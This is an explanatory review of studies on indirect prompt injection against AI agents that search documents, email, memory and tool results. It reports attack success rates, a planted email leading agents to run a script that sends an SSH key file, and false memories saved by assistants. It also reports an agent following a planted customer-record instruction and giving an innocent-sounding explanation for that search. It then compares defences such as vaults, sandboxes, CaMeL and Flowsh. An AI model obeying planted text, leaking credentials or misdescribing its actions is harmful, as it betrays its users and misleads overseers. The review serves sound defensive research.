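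Zhou and colleagues had more success with a filter that combines three signs: how well a page matches the question, whether it looks written to manipulate a search engine, and whether it appears to contain instructions. With keyword search, the share of planted pages in the top ten fell from 94% to 16%. The filter removed about 0.6% of honest results and barely affected search quality.

However, Zhou and colleagues tested this filter under favourable conditions. They trained and tested it on the same four kinds of page, and no attacker tried to get around it. It was also much weaker against instructions phrased as ordinary questions, up to half of which still got through. The planted sentence in RADE read like a product description, so it might have got through as well.

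Yin and colleagues trained a small model on examples of the attacks in their shopping search. They report that it scored 97.3% at detecting them, on a measure that counts both missed attacks and false alarms. None of the ready-made defences they tried worked against every attack.

### From search result to stolen file

Chang and colleagues also tested what agents did after the search. They used one employee's emails from a public research collection of messages from the energy company Enron. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions that this employee might ask, such as how to correct errors in recorded deals. For each question, the researchers put one malicious email in the mailbox and asked an agent to summarise the emails on that subject. They ran each test five times, for 50 trials per condition.

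The malicious email was disguised as an access error, with a message that the agent had to run a script from the IT department before it could read the emails. The script took a file from the folder that holds the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers. In the test, the file was harmless and the script sent it to an address on the same machine.

The researchers tried this with a single agent that had all the tools, and with a team in which a coordinating agent gave separate jobs to agents for searching email, writing code and running it. The table gives the share of trials in which the script ran and sent the file:

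| Malicious email | GPT-4o, single agent | GPT-4o, team | GPT-4o mini, single agent | GPT-4o mini, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the prompt, no search | 2% | 58% | 4% | 54% |
| With the question in front | 2% | 56% | 18% | 56% |
| With a tuned prefix | 4% | 72% | 26% | 42% |
| With the prefix and the question | 2% | 80% | 22% | 36% |

The study's best-known result is a rate of 80% (40 of 50 trials), which Chang and colleagues describe as "over 80%" in their summary. It applies to one model in one arrangement, where code ran without anyone's approval. The same model working alone almost never ran the script.

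The researchers suggest that the team was more vulnerable because each agent saw only part of the task. The agent that ran the code received it from another agent and never saw the suspicious email. That is plausible, and it would be a serious problem for systems that divide work this way. But the email for the team also named the agent that should run the script, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of dividing the work.

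The search returned the malicious email in all of these trials, including those where the email merely repeated the question. Retrieval therefore didn't require tuning here, even though the agents often shortened the question to a few keywords before searching. There may have been few other emails that matched the searches. The researchers say the questions covered subjects with many relevant emails, but they describe the mailbox only as having more than 50 sent and received messages. It's also unclear whether tuning made the agents more likely to obey the email. The rate at which they obeyed rose with tuning for the GPT-4o team and fell for the GPT-4o mini team, and ten questions are too few to explain why.

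In a different task, a malicious email that told the agent to copy the attacker's text into outgoing messages needed tuning to be found reliably. It reached the top five results in 56% of GPT-4o's searches with only the question placed before its text, and in all of them with a tuned prefix.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, so these rates are out of date. Newer studies of retrieved text measure other things. Thornton found that planted documents got GPT-5.3 to pass on harmful instructions in 7 of 15 tests (46.7%), but the model had no tools, so it couldn't send anything. Zhou and colleagues showed 104 planted pages to two small open models and couldn't confirm that either model had obeyed any of them. Those pages asked for harmless tasks, such as encoding the answer in a cipher, and some of the models' attempts contained mistakes, so the models may have lacked the skill to obey.

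## How often do agents obey, and can they be trained to refuse?

How often an agent obeys a planted instruction depends on the model, the wording and what the instruction asks for. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time on one 2026 benchmark, even with 15 attempts. In a different test, described in *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), planted documents made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 save a false memory about its user in 91.5% of attempts. Training can make models refuse more often, but the most detailed experiments on requests like those in RADE used small, now outdated models.

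### A product of conditional rates

The chance of a theft is the product of the five links' rates, each counted only over the cases in which the earlier links held. The rates in this example are invented:

| Link | Invented rate | Chance that the chain gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| The record is in the corpus | 100% | 100% |
| The search returns it | 50% | 50% |
| The model obeys it | 10% | 5% |
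| The agent reads a key | 40% | 2% |
| The agent sends the key to the attacker | 50% | 1% |

At these rates, one search in a hundred would lead to a theft. If training cut obedience from 10% to 1%, one search in a thousand would. Cutting any of the other rates to a tenth would help just as much, so the attack could become rare even if the model didn't refuse every time.

Multiplying rates from separate experiments can give the wrong answer. Suppose one agent in ten obeys every instruction it finds and the other nine obey none. One test would show that 10% of agents read keys, and a separate test would show that 10% send data out. The product is 1%, but the real rate of theft is 10%, because the same agents read the key and send it.

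### False memories, measured in stages

Pulipaka and colleagues measured a similar chain both stage by stage and from start to finish. They attacked assistants that keep notes about a user between conversations. The attacker hides text in a document or web page that the user gives the assistant, and this text gets the assistant to save a false note. The note might be that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. This false note can then steer the assistant in a later conversation, when the document is no longer there. The attack resembles TRADE, in which the agent itself stored the planted text.

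The researchers measured how often an assistant saved the false memory, how often a later search returned it once saved, and how often the assistant acted on it once returned. For attacks on agents' actions, such as handling files or running programs, they tested saving on 200 combinations of a document and a goal. They tested retrieval and action in a simulated workspace, on 100 tasks related to the false memory and 100 unrelated ones.

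The table gives the results for related tasks. The assistants decided what to save, and a separate model picked which memories to retrieve. The last column is the product of the three rates.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
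| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

When Pulipaka and colleagues carried each memory through all three stages in the wording the assistant had saved, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. The top rate is well below the 79% obtained by multiplying the success rates of the separate stages. One likely reason is that the separate tests of the later stages used different memories, which the researchers had directly told the models to save. When a model refused, they used the memory from a model that had agreed.

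Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the hardest model to attack, but almost all of its resistance came at the first stage. Once a false memory was in its prompt, the model acted on that memory in 60% of related tasks. A model that is good at rejecting suspicious documents may therefore still act on false notes in its memory.

The attacker's wording also mattered a great deal. The researchers compared their planted text, which they had optimised to work across many documents, with a simpler text disguised as a user review. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 2.5% of attempts with the simple text and 91.5% with the optimised one, so testing only the simple text would have made GPT-5.5 seem nearly immune.

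#### Warnings in the prompt

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to make the models resist without retraining them. An optimised warning in the standing instructions worked best. With it, no model saved more than 2.5% of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions. When the attacker adapted to the warning, the rate rose to 37.5% for Kimi K2.6 and 7% for GPT-5.5, but stayed at 4% or less for the other four models.

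Another defence was to mark the document as untrusted and tell the model not to save memories from it. This cut the rate to 2% for GPT-5.5 but only to 70% for GPT-5.4. Developers therefore can't assume that marking that works well on one model will work on another, even one from the same company.

The researchers then tried 25 attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 succeeded on each. They had picked attacks that had already worked, so the Claude result doesn't contradict Sonnet 4.6's low rates in the main tests. The result shows that the attack works on real products, but not how often a new attempt would succeed.

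### Retrieval injection

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* comes closer to RADE because its planted text is in material the agent looks up. The benchmark tests 12 kinds of attack on 10 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Its agents ran real tools through MCP, and the researchers then checked the files and programs on the machine to see whether each attack had worked, which is better evidence than a model's statement that it has done something.

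The "retrieval injection" attack succeeded 20% of the time on average, with rates from 0% to 75%:

| Model | Attack succeeded | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 75% |
| Qwen3 30B | 15% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
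| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 0% |

The five models at 0% probably scored that low because they rarely saw the malicious instruction, not because they resisted it. In the benchmark's example, the user asks for a museum's opening hours, and the agent has to find and read a file that contains both the hours and the instruction. The benchmark counts a task as complete if the agent called the tools it needed. These five models completed at most 10% of tasks, so they seem to have rarely opened the file.

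The other five models averaged 40%. Dividing each model's attack rate by its completion rate gives a rough estimate of how often it obeyed after reading the text. The estimate is 75% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 73% for GPT-4o mini, 50% for Claude Sonnet 4, 40% for GPT-5 and 38% for Qwen3 30B.

These rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 trials per model, probably four user tasks each combined with five attack tasks. GPT-5's 30% would then be six successes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Even zero successes in 20 trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 17%. We therefore can't tell from these results whether GPT-5 resisted better than Claude Sonnet 4.

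The attacker's tasks were to copy a phone number into another local file, change a phone number, write a login key into a text file, stop a running program or save a list of the agent's tools. None involved an API key or sent anything off the machine. A model might refuse to send out a file of keys but agree to copy a phone number. On the other hand, the planted text in the example was a blunt order to the agent, and a subtler text like the one in RADE might work more often.

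The test also did not include semantic search. In the example, the agent searched a folder for a file name and found one match, so the planted text did not have to outrank other documents. Where it does, an attack's overall success rate would be these rates multiplied by the chance that the search retrieves the planted text from among legitimate documents. Chang and colleagues measured that chance.

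### Stronger models

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at calling tools and following instructions. Across all 12 attacks, attempts tended to succeed more often against models that completed more user tasks, with a correlation of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect).

Part of that correlation comes from how the benchmark works. An attack succeeds only if the agent calls tools correctly, so a model that uses tools poorly will look safe. In one of the 12 attacks, a malicious tool includes an unnecessary field for the name of the model calling it. An agent that fills in every field completes the user's task and fails the security test with the same call.

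The ranking also has large exceptions. Attacks succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-5, which completed 84% of user tasks, but 59% of the time on GPT-4o mini, an older and much weaker model that completed 72%. Attacks on Qwen3 30B succeeded less often than attacks on the smaller Qwen3 8B (27% against 47%), although Qwen3 30B also completed fewer tasks.

GPT-5's results varied even more between attacks, so a single vulnerability score would hide large differences. It almost never obeyed a tool result disguised as a user message (0.3%) or a false error message (1.3%), but the attack succeeded 49% of the time when the malicious instruction was in a tool's description.

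The researchers ran a fairer comparison on Qwen3 8B, with and without its "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it acts. Thinking raised task completion from 51% to 65% and successful attacks from 47% to 57%. Differences in size or safety training can't explain this result, because the same model was used in both conditions. The result supports the claim that greater capability brings greater vulnerability, but only for one small model. Newer Anthropic models have become both more capable and harder to attack, so capability and vulnerability don't have to rise together.

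### What a detector cost

The MSB researchers also tested MCIP, a small model trained to spot risky exchanges between an agent and its tools. On average across all ten models and 12 attacks, MCIP cut the rate of successful attacks from 40.4% to 28.7%. It also cut the rate of completed user tasks from 56.5% to 48.9%, because it sometimes blocked calls that the agent needed.

The researchers combined these effects into one score by multiplying the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed. With the detector, the average score rose slightly, from 33.7% to 34.9%. Qwen3 8B benefited most, as its attack success rate halved with little loss in completed tasks. GPT-5's score fell because its task completion rate dropped by 14 percentage points, while its attack success rate dropped by only four.

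The score treats a lost task and a successful attack as about equally bad. A company with valuable keys might accept losing one task in eight to stop more than a quarter of attacks. Even with the detector, more than a quarter of all attempts succeeded. The results are also averages over many kinds of attack, so they don't show how well MCIP catches attacks planted in retrieved documents.

### Refusing harmless-sounding requests

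Halloran tested whether training could teach models to refuse the kind of request that had worked in RADE. The training needed many examples of attacks without suspicious words, and Halloran built them from the public CVE catalogue, which then held 291,161 vulnerabilities. About 34,000 involved malicious code, remote access, stolen credentials or the Linux operating system.

GPT-4o turned these entries into commands, picked out 1,150 attacks that the Filesystem server's tools could carry out, and rewrote each as a friendly request. In one, the user asks for a quick look at a program's logs because they might contain hints about credentials. Halloran set aside 115 requests for testing and used the other 1,035 for training, along with the same number of harmless requests.

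Halloran compared two methods:

- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains a model on pairs of responses, so that it becomes more likely to give the better one. For an attack, the better response was a fixed refusal.
- **RAG-Pref** leaves the model unchanged. For each new request, it searches the training examples for similar ones, both harmful and harmless, and adds them to the prompt to show the model what to avoid and what to prefer.

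#### Ten refusals out of ten

Because a model's answers vary, Halloran put each test request to each model ten times. Under the main measure, strict refusal, a model gets credit for a request only if it refuses all ten times. If a model had an independent 90% chance of refusing each attempt, its strict refusal rate would be only about 35% (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

The eight models had between one and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That is small even for 2025. The table gives the average strict refusal rate that Halloran reports for all eight, and the rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which did best:

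| Method | Average of all models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 8.5% | 23.8% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 34% |
| RAG-Pref | 12.2% | 73.4% |
| DPO and RAG-Pref | 24.1% | 79.8% |

The averages suggest that DPO made the models worse, yet Halloran describes it as an average improvement of 87%. The 6.7% average also can't be right for all eight models. Two of them reached 34% and 23.9% after DPO, so the average would be at least 7.2% even if the other six had never passed the strict test. The results for individual models are more reliable, and they support Halloran's conclusion that the two methods work best together.

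The benefits were uneven. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained to reason step by step reached only 24.8% with both methods, and longer DPO training made little difference.

#### Strict or average refusal

Halloran argues that average refusal rates make models look safer than they are, because one successful attack can be enough to compromise a machine. With both methods, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97% of the time on average, but its strict rate, the share of requests it refused in all ten attempts, was 79.8%.

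The strict rate is the right measure if an attacker can repeat the same request on one victim. But with a planted record, the attacker may get only one chance with each agent that finds it. The average is therefore more useful for the product of link rates, because it gives the chance that the model will refuse on that one occasion.

With RAG-Pref, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model refused 64.3% of the time on average, and its strict rate was 19.3%. If it had been equally likely to refuse every request, its strict rate would have been about 1%. The model therefore reliably refused some requests and often accepted others. An attacker who can find out which ones it accepts will be refused much less than 64.3% of the time.

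#### From direct requests to planted records

Halloran sent every request directly to the model as if the user had written it, with no planted record or search. A classifier judged the wording of the model's reply, not whether anything had happened to a file. The experiment measures whether the model agrees to help with a suspicious request, which is only part of what RADE exploited.

Handling a planted record well also takes a different skill from refusing a user's harmful request, because the model should ignore the harmful instruction in the search result and still finish the user's task. If it refused the whole task, it would protect the environment variables but leave the user without an answer, and attackers could plant records just to stop agents from working.

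After training, the models still accepted nearly all of the 171 harmless test requests, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything. But Claude had written the first drafts of the harmless requests as everyday uses of the tools, while the harmful ones came from a separate process, so the models may have learned to recognise differences in style between the two sets. The harmful test requests also came from the same process as the training examples, so RAG-Pref's search for similar examples was probably more successful than it would be against a new attacker.

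### Current models

The newest figures come mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. These are the published rates for several of Anthropic's 2026 models:

| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
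| Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Opus 5 | 0% |
| Coding agent, 200 attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| Coding agent, 200 attempts per scenario | Fable 5 | 0.41% |
| Agent that controls a screen, one attempt | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% |
| Agent that controls a screen, by the 200th attempt | Opus 4.6 | 78.6% |

The Decoder reports the browser results and the results from the benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan runs. A June summary by Digital Applied (2026) covers the coding results, and VentureBeat reports the results for the agent that controls a screen.

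Agents are obeying planted instructions less often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and in its September card it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The cards don't separate the effect of training from that of other changes between models.

Small gaps in the table mean little. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so their 0.2-point gap probably reflects those safeguards or chance. Opus 5's perfect record in the browser is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, if each of the 129 scenarios counts as one trial.

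#### Counting repeated attempts

Attack success rates measured over different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. Attacks on Opus 4.6's screen-controlling agent succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts, so a result for one kind of agent can't be assumed to hold for another.

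If every attempt on the screen-controlling agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached 79% after only eight attempts. They needed 200, which suggests that the attack worked quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. Results for Halloran's small models were uneven in the same way.

Fable 5's 0.41% is also ambiguous. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the share of all attempts that worked, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰).

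An attacker who plants a record can't easily make 200 attempts on the same victim. But many victims use the same public model, and the attacker can buy access to it, test many versions of the record in private, and plant only the one that works best.

#### Independent tests

*The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes ten runs against one of these models, Fable 5. The user asked the agent to summarise a software project that contained only a simple README, and planted text led it step by step towards running untrusted code. In two runs the agent inspected the code carefully and refused, and in four runs Anthropic's safety classifiers reacted.

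If those six runs don't overlap and the classifiers stopped the attack each time, at most four of the ten succeeded. Four in ten would still be far more than 0.41%, but the two figures measure different things. The system card covers many scenarios, while veganmosfet developed one attack and looked for a way to make it work. The researcher also found Fable 5 probably more robust than Opus 4.8, which ran the code more reliably. Fable 5 was also more robust in Anthropic's own results.

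*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a more critical review from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable setbacks. Yet Anthropic's June system card reports that Mythos 5 has the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark.

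Both can be true. In the same card, Mythos 5 scores between Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on tests of coding and computer use, so it did worse than one of them. Simula's main objection is that the card reports the setbacks under a reassuring headline. To judge whether a coding agent is safe, a reader needs the coding results rather than the overall verdict.

The security company Reco found that Fable 5 could also follow a planted instruction in a customer database, even though its standing instructions told it to treat text in customer records as data. Reco planted a note in one record telling the agent to look up another company's deals. The agent ran the search while preparing a follow-up message for the user, and described it as a check that the user wouldn't interfere with an existing deal. Claude had given a similarly innocent explanation for the planted sentence in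 RADE. Reco reports only this one case and gives no success rate, and the search alone sent nothing to an outsider.

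## What breaks the chain if the model obeys?

Even if the model follows every instruction it finds, the agent can't leak a key it can't read or send one to an address its machine can't reach. The easiest defense based on these limits is to keep keys away from tools that don't need them, which would have stopped the RADE key theft. The most thorough is to enforce rules outside the model about where data came from and where it may go. Two designs of this kind stopped every attack in tests published in late 2026, but agents completed fewer tasks under them.

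### Controlling and labelling what enters the corpus

The owner of a corpus can let only approved people add texts to it. An outsider then has to break into an account or get a document past a reviewer. Reviewing takes time, and the agent loses access to everything outside the reviewed set, such as current documentation and public forums.

This control wouldn't have stopped RADE, because the user who added the malicious file was allowed to add files to the database. It also can't help a service like Sentry, which has to accept reports from strangers.

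A system that has to accept outside text can label it with its origin. Errico and colleagues recommend tracking origins through an agent's whole workflow. These labels are dependable only if a program outside the model reads them and blocks certain actions, because a model can follow instructions in text it was told to treat as data. In Reco's test, Fable 5 followed an instruction in a customer record despite standing instructions to treat such records as data.

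Labels also have to last, because weeks may pass between a user saving a file and an agent finding it. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command-line tool for agents. The tool stores a label with each file, so a file from an untrusted website still counts as untrusted in a later session. But each label covers a whole file, so if a vector database keeps all its texts in one file, a single untrusted text would make the whole database untrusted. The rules would then restrict the agent even when it retrieved only harmless documents.

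### Keeping keys out of reach

Anthropic reasons that credentials can't leak from the agent's isolated environment if they never enter it, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The simplest step is to give each program only the keys it needs. Radosevich and Halloran's scanner recommends this, and also advises against keeping sensitive information in environment variables at all. Flowsh clears the variables that a command would otherwise inherit. A program that needs a key then fails until someone supplies it another way. Clearing variables also leaves .env files exposed, as in ContextCrush.

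#### A vault that makes the call

A credential vault lets an agent use a key without seeing it. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault made by their employer, Corvic AI. The vault gives each outside service a connector tied to one web address. The agent's code receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to that address, a trusted program outside the agent's environment adds the key.

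In two experiments on September 27, 2026, the researchers ran code inside the agent's environment that looked for keys in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and its own requests before they left it. The code also contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had added a key to the wrong request, and called OpenAI's service without supplying a key. It found no keys, and OpenAI rejected the calls because they carried none. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code held no key, so the vault must have added one. All 16 security checks passed.

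However, only the GitHub connector worked. The other was for FRED, an economic data service, and the vault's settings put the key in the wrong part of the request, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues present this as a failure that leaked nothing, which is fair. But the failure weakens the other checks in that experiment, because a vault that supplied no key would have passed them too. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem, but it didn't include the search of file locations.

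Neither experiment included a planted record. Instead, the researchers rated eight threats with and without the vault, on a scale where 25 is the worst. These scores are their own judgements. Six of them were:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a key into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Agent finds a key in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| Key goes to the wrong website | 20 | 4 |
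| Thief reuses a long-lived key | 20 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The last two scores remain high because an agent that can't reveal a key can still use it. If the GitHub connector has permission to write, a planted record could get the agent to copy private code into a public repository. The vault is an improvement because it stops the attacker from keeping the key and using it later, but it doesn't protect the data the key gives access to. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend separate connectors for reading and writing, and a check outside the model on what each request does.

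### Isolation and limits on what can leave

A virtual machine isolates the agent more than a sandbox does by giving it a separate simulated computer. Either can protect secrets kept outside it, even if the agent downloads and runs an attacker's program, as agents did in the agentjacking tests.

Anthropic says its engineers have put the most effort into this kind of containment, and that many of the most surprising security failures have occurred there. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), some of the failures that made the company change its designs involved outbound routes it had deliberately left open.

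wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude* summarises one of them. A malicious file in Claude's working folder contained an attacker's key for Anthropic's own service. Claude used that key to upload files. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its list of approved destinations, and the files arrived in the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this with a filter that accepts only the key issued for the current session.

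A list of approved addresses isn't enough if anyone can open an account at one of them, as they can at Slack, GitHub and most other services that people want agents to use. Blocking uploads while letting the agent read web pages isn't enough either, because the agent can put a secret in the address of a page it requests, so Kim and colleagues treat every request as outgoing data.

### Rules that follow the data

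Information-flow control combines labels with rules about sensitive calls. One label records whether data came from a trusted source, and another records who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

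Flowsh applies this rule to messages, where R is the set of people or sites allowed to read everything the agent has used:

sending is allowed if everything used is trusted, or if the recipient is in R

In RADE, the planted sentence would be untrusted and only the user would be allowed to read the keys. So the rule would block a message containing the keys from going to a colleague, even though Claude believed it was using a security feature.

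#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, splits the agent's work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request but no search results, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. The reading model extracts details such as dates from untrusted text, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program. A planted record can change the values the program uses, but it can't add a tool call.

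An attacker can still steal data just by changing a value. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in some messages and write to him. An attacker who can post where the agent looks could supply a different address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks those labels before a sensitive call.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. The check could reject the plan to write to Bob because the address comes from an untrusted source. It then reports which path broke the rule to the planning model, which can try again. The check covers some paths that would never occur in practice, so it may also block safe plans.

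In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in which one agent coordinates four specialists. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results.

CaMeL couldn't carry out the RADE user's request, because its planning model can't plan "any returned actions" before the search returns them. That would stop the theft, but it would also keep CaMeL from following a legitimate setup guide whose steps the planning model hasn't seen.

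The same study found a gap when CaMeL agents work together. The researchers planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the label showing where the data came from was lost between them.

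The researchers' successor, multi-CaMeL, came out in October 2026 and keeps instructions and data in separate channels. It rejects any instruction that contains something a tool returned. They ran 949 attack tests on each of the five models under each condition:

| Protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0% |

On the 112 coordination tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The attack results are not very informative about GPT-5.5, because it resisted every attack without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without its rules on data values, so they didn't test whether those rules would stop an attack like the one on Bob's address.

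#### Flowsh

CaMeL works best with tools that have predictable effects, such as sending an email. A terminal command is harder to judge in advance because it can start a program that reads many files and contacts other computers. Flowsh, published at the end of November 2026, monitors what each command does. It holds back file changes until they pass the rules and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave the machine.

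Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three sandboxes, using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and 89 command-line tasks. For the attacks, they assumed the worst: once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. These are the results with nobody available to approve anything:

| Protection | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
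|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox, with a list of approved sites | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox, which blocks changes to files and most sites | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

The standard sandbox did better against theft than its 7.7% attack success rate suggests. All three successful attacks changed a settings file that could run code later, and none sent private data out. But the attackers in this test tried to send data to their own server. The approved list included GitHub, so an attacker with a GitHub account might have succeeded.

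On the office tasks, Flowsh failed only in runs that combined untrusted text with private data. It completed 6 of those 27 runs, and all 24 of the runs that used only trusted data or only public data. An attacker needs that combination, but so does an agent that answers outside emails using company files.

Allowing approvals raised completion of the office tasks to 88.2%, with about 1.2 approval requests per completed task. The lax sandbox needed 6.7 requests for the same safety guarantee. These figures assume the approver never makes a mistake. Flowsh also made tasks take 17% to 34% longer and used 17% to 55% more tokens.

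The rules depend on accurate labels. Flowsh gives a whole website one label, so it can't distinguish a company's own GitHub project from a stranger's. The researchers labelled software package registries as trusted, although strangers can publish on many of them. If a user asked for a package that turned out to be malicious, Flowsh could let the package send private data anywhere, because nothing labelled untrusted was involved.

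### When the user has already said yes

Many agents ask a person to approve sensitive calls. According to Forkast, users of Claude Code approved about 93% of such requests. That rate doesn't measure how often people approve attacks, since most requests are harmless, but it does suggest a habit of approving. Someone who refused 7% of requests at random would approve all six calls in the RADE key theft about 65% of the time (0.93⁶ ≈ 0.65).

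Approval is even weaker when the user has asked the agent to act on whatever it finds. A person can normally check a call against the task they had in mind, but the RADE user had no particular actions in mind, so almost any call could look like part of the job. Listing settings, channels and colleagues would have seemed harmless, and only the two attempts to post a message would have shown that data was about to be sent out. If an approval request shows the call but not the text that prompted it, the user also has no reason to suspect that the instruction came from a stranger. Even reading the text might not help, as none of the 15 people in the README study spotted the malicious instruction.

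A second model can approve commands instead. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Forkast reports that it blocked only about 0.4% of harmless commands but let through about 17% of "overeager" actions. Overeager actions aren't the same as attacks by planted records, but a model would still find it hard to decide what goes too far when the user has allowed everything. In one TRADE run, Claude itself cited the user's permission as a reason to carry out a command it had just called dangerous.

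Approval works better if requests are rare and specific. A sandbox cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%, according to Forkast. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request was about the attack itself. A request could also state that a key is about to go to a named person because of text from an unknown source. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people make better decisions with this information.

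A general permission, such as "do whatever it says", also shouldn't change any labels, so a stranger's text should stay untrusted. A user can still reasonably approve one message to one person.

### The single change that would have stopped RADE

The user in the RADE demonstration could have prevented the key theft by removing the Everything server from Claude Desktop's configuration. That server held both keys, and the user's task didn't need it. Claude could still have obeyed the planted sentence and searched the home folder for keys, but the two stolen keys would no longer have been in the configuration file.

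Other measures would have had mixed results:

| Change | Would it have stopped the key theft? |
|---|---|
| Letting only the user add files to the database | No, because the user added the malicious file |
| A sandbox for terminal commands | No, because Claude used MCP tools and ran no commands |
| A list of approved network addresses | No, because Slack would have been on it |
| A Slack tool that can post only in one channel | Yes, unless the attacker could read that channel |
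| A vault | Yes, because the tool would have had no keys to list |
| CaMeL | Yes, but it couldn't have carried out the user's request |
| Flowsh's rule, applied to Slack messages | Yes, if the system had labelled the file untrusted |
| Approval of each call | Only if the user had read the message and refused |

Removing the Everything server wouldn't have prevented the other RADE attack, in which Claude used the Filesystem server to give an attacker remote access. Limiting the Filesystem server to one project folder would have blocked its access to the list of accepted login keys.

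Both changes follow from a general rule that Errico and colleagues suggest, which is to choose tools so that no single agent can read private data, read untrusted text and also send messages out. Willison calls the combination of these three abilities the "lethal trifecta".

### Where protection is thin

Few products made for MCP protect the host, the application that runs the agent. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, compared 13 defences with 49 kinds of attack and assigned each attack to the part of the system best placed to stop it, which for credential theft was the host. The best defence covered 38% of the attacks assigned to the host, and three covered none.

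Network connections had even less protection. According to the survey's text, only one defence covers any attacks there, but its table lists three, along with ten defences that cover none. This gap matters less for planted records, because the attacker doesn't need to intercept network traffic.

Protection was strongest in the marketplaces where people find tools, and one product covered every attack there. But marketplace checks look for malicious tools, and all four servers in RADE were legitimate.

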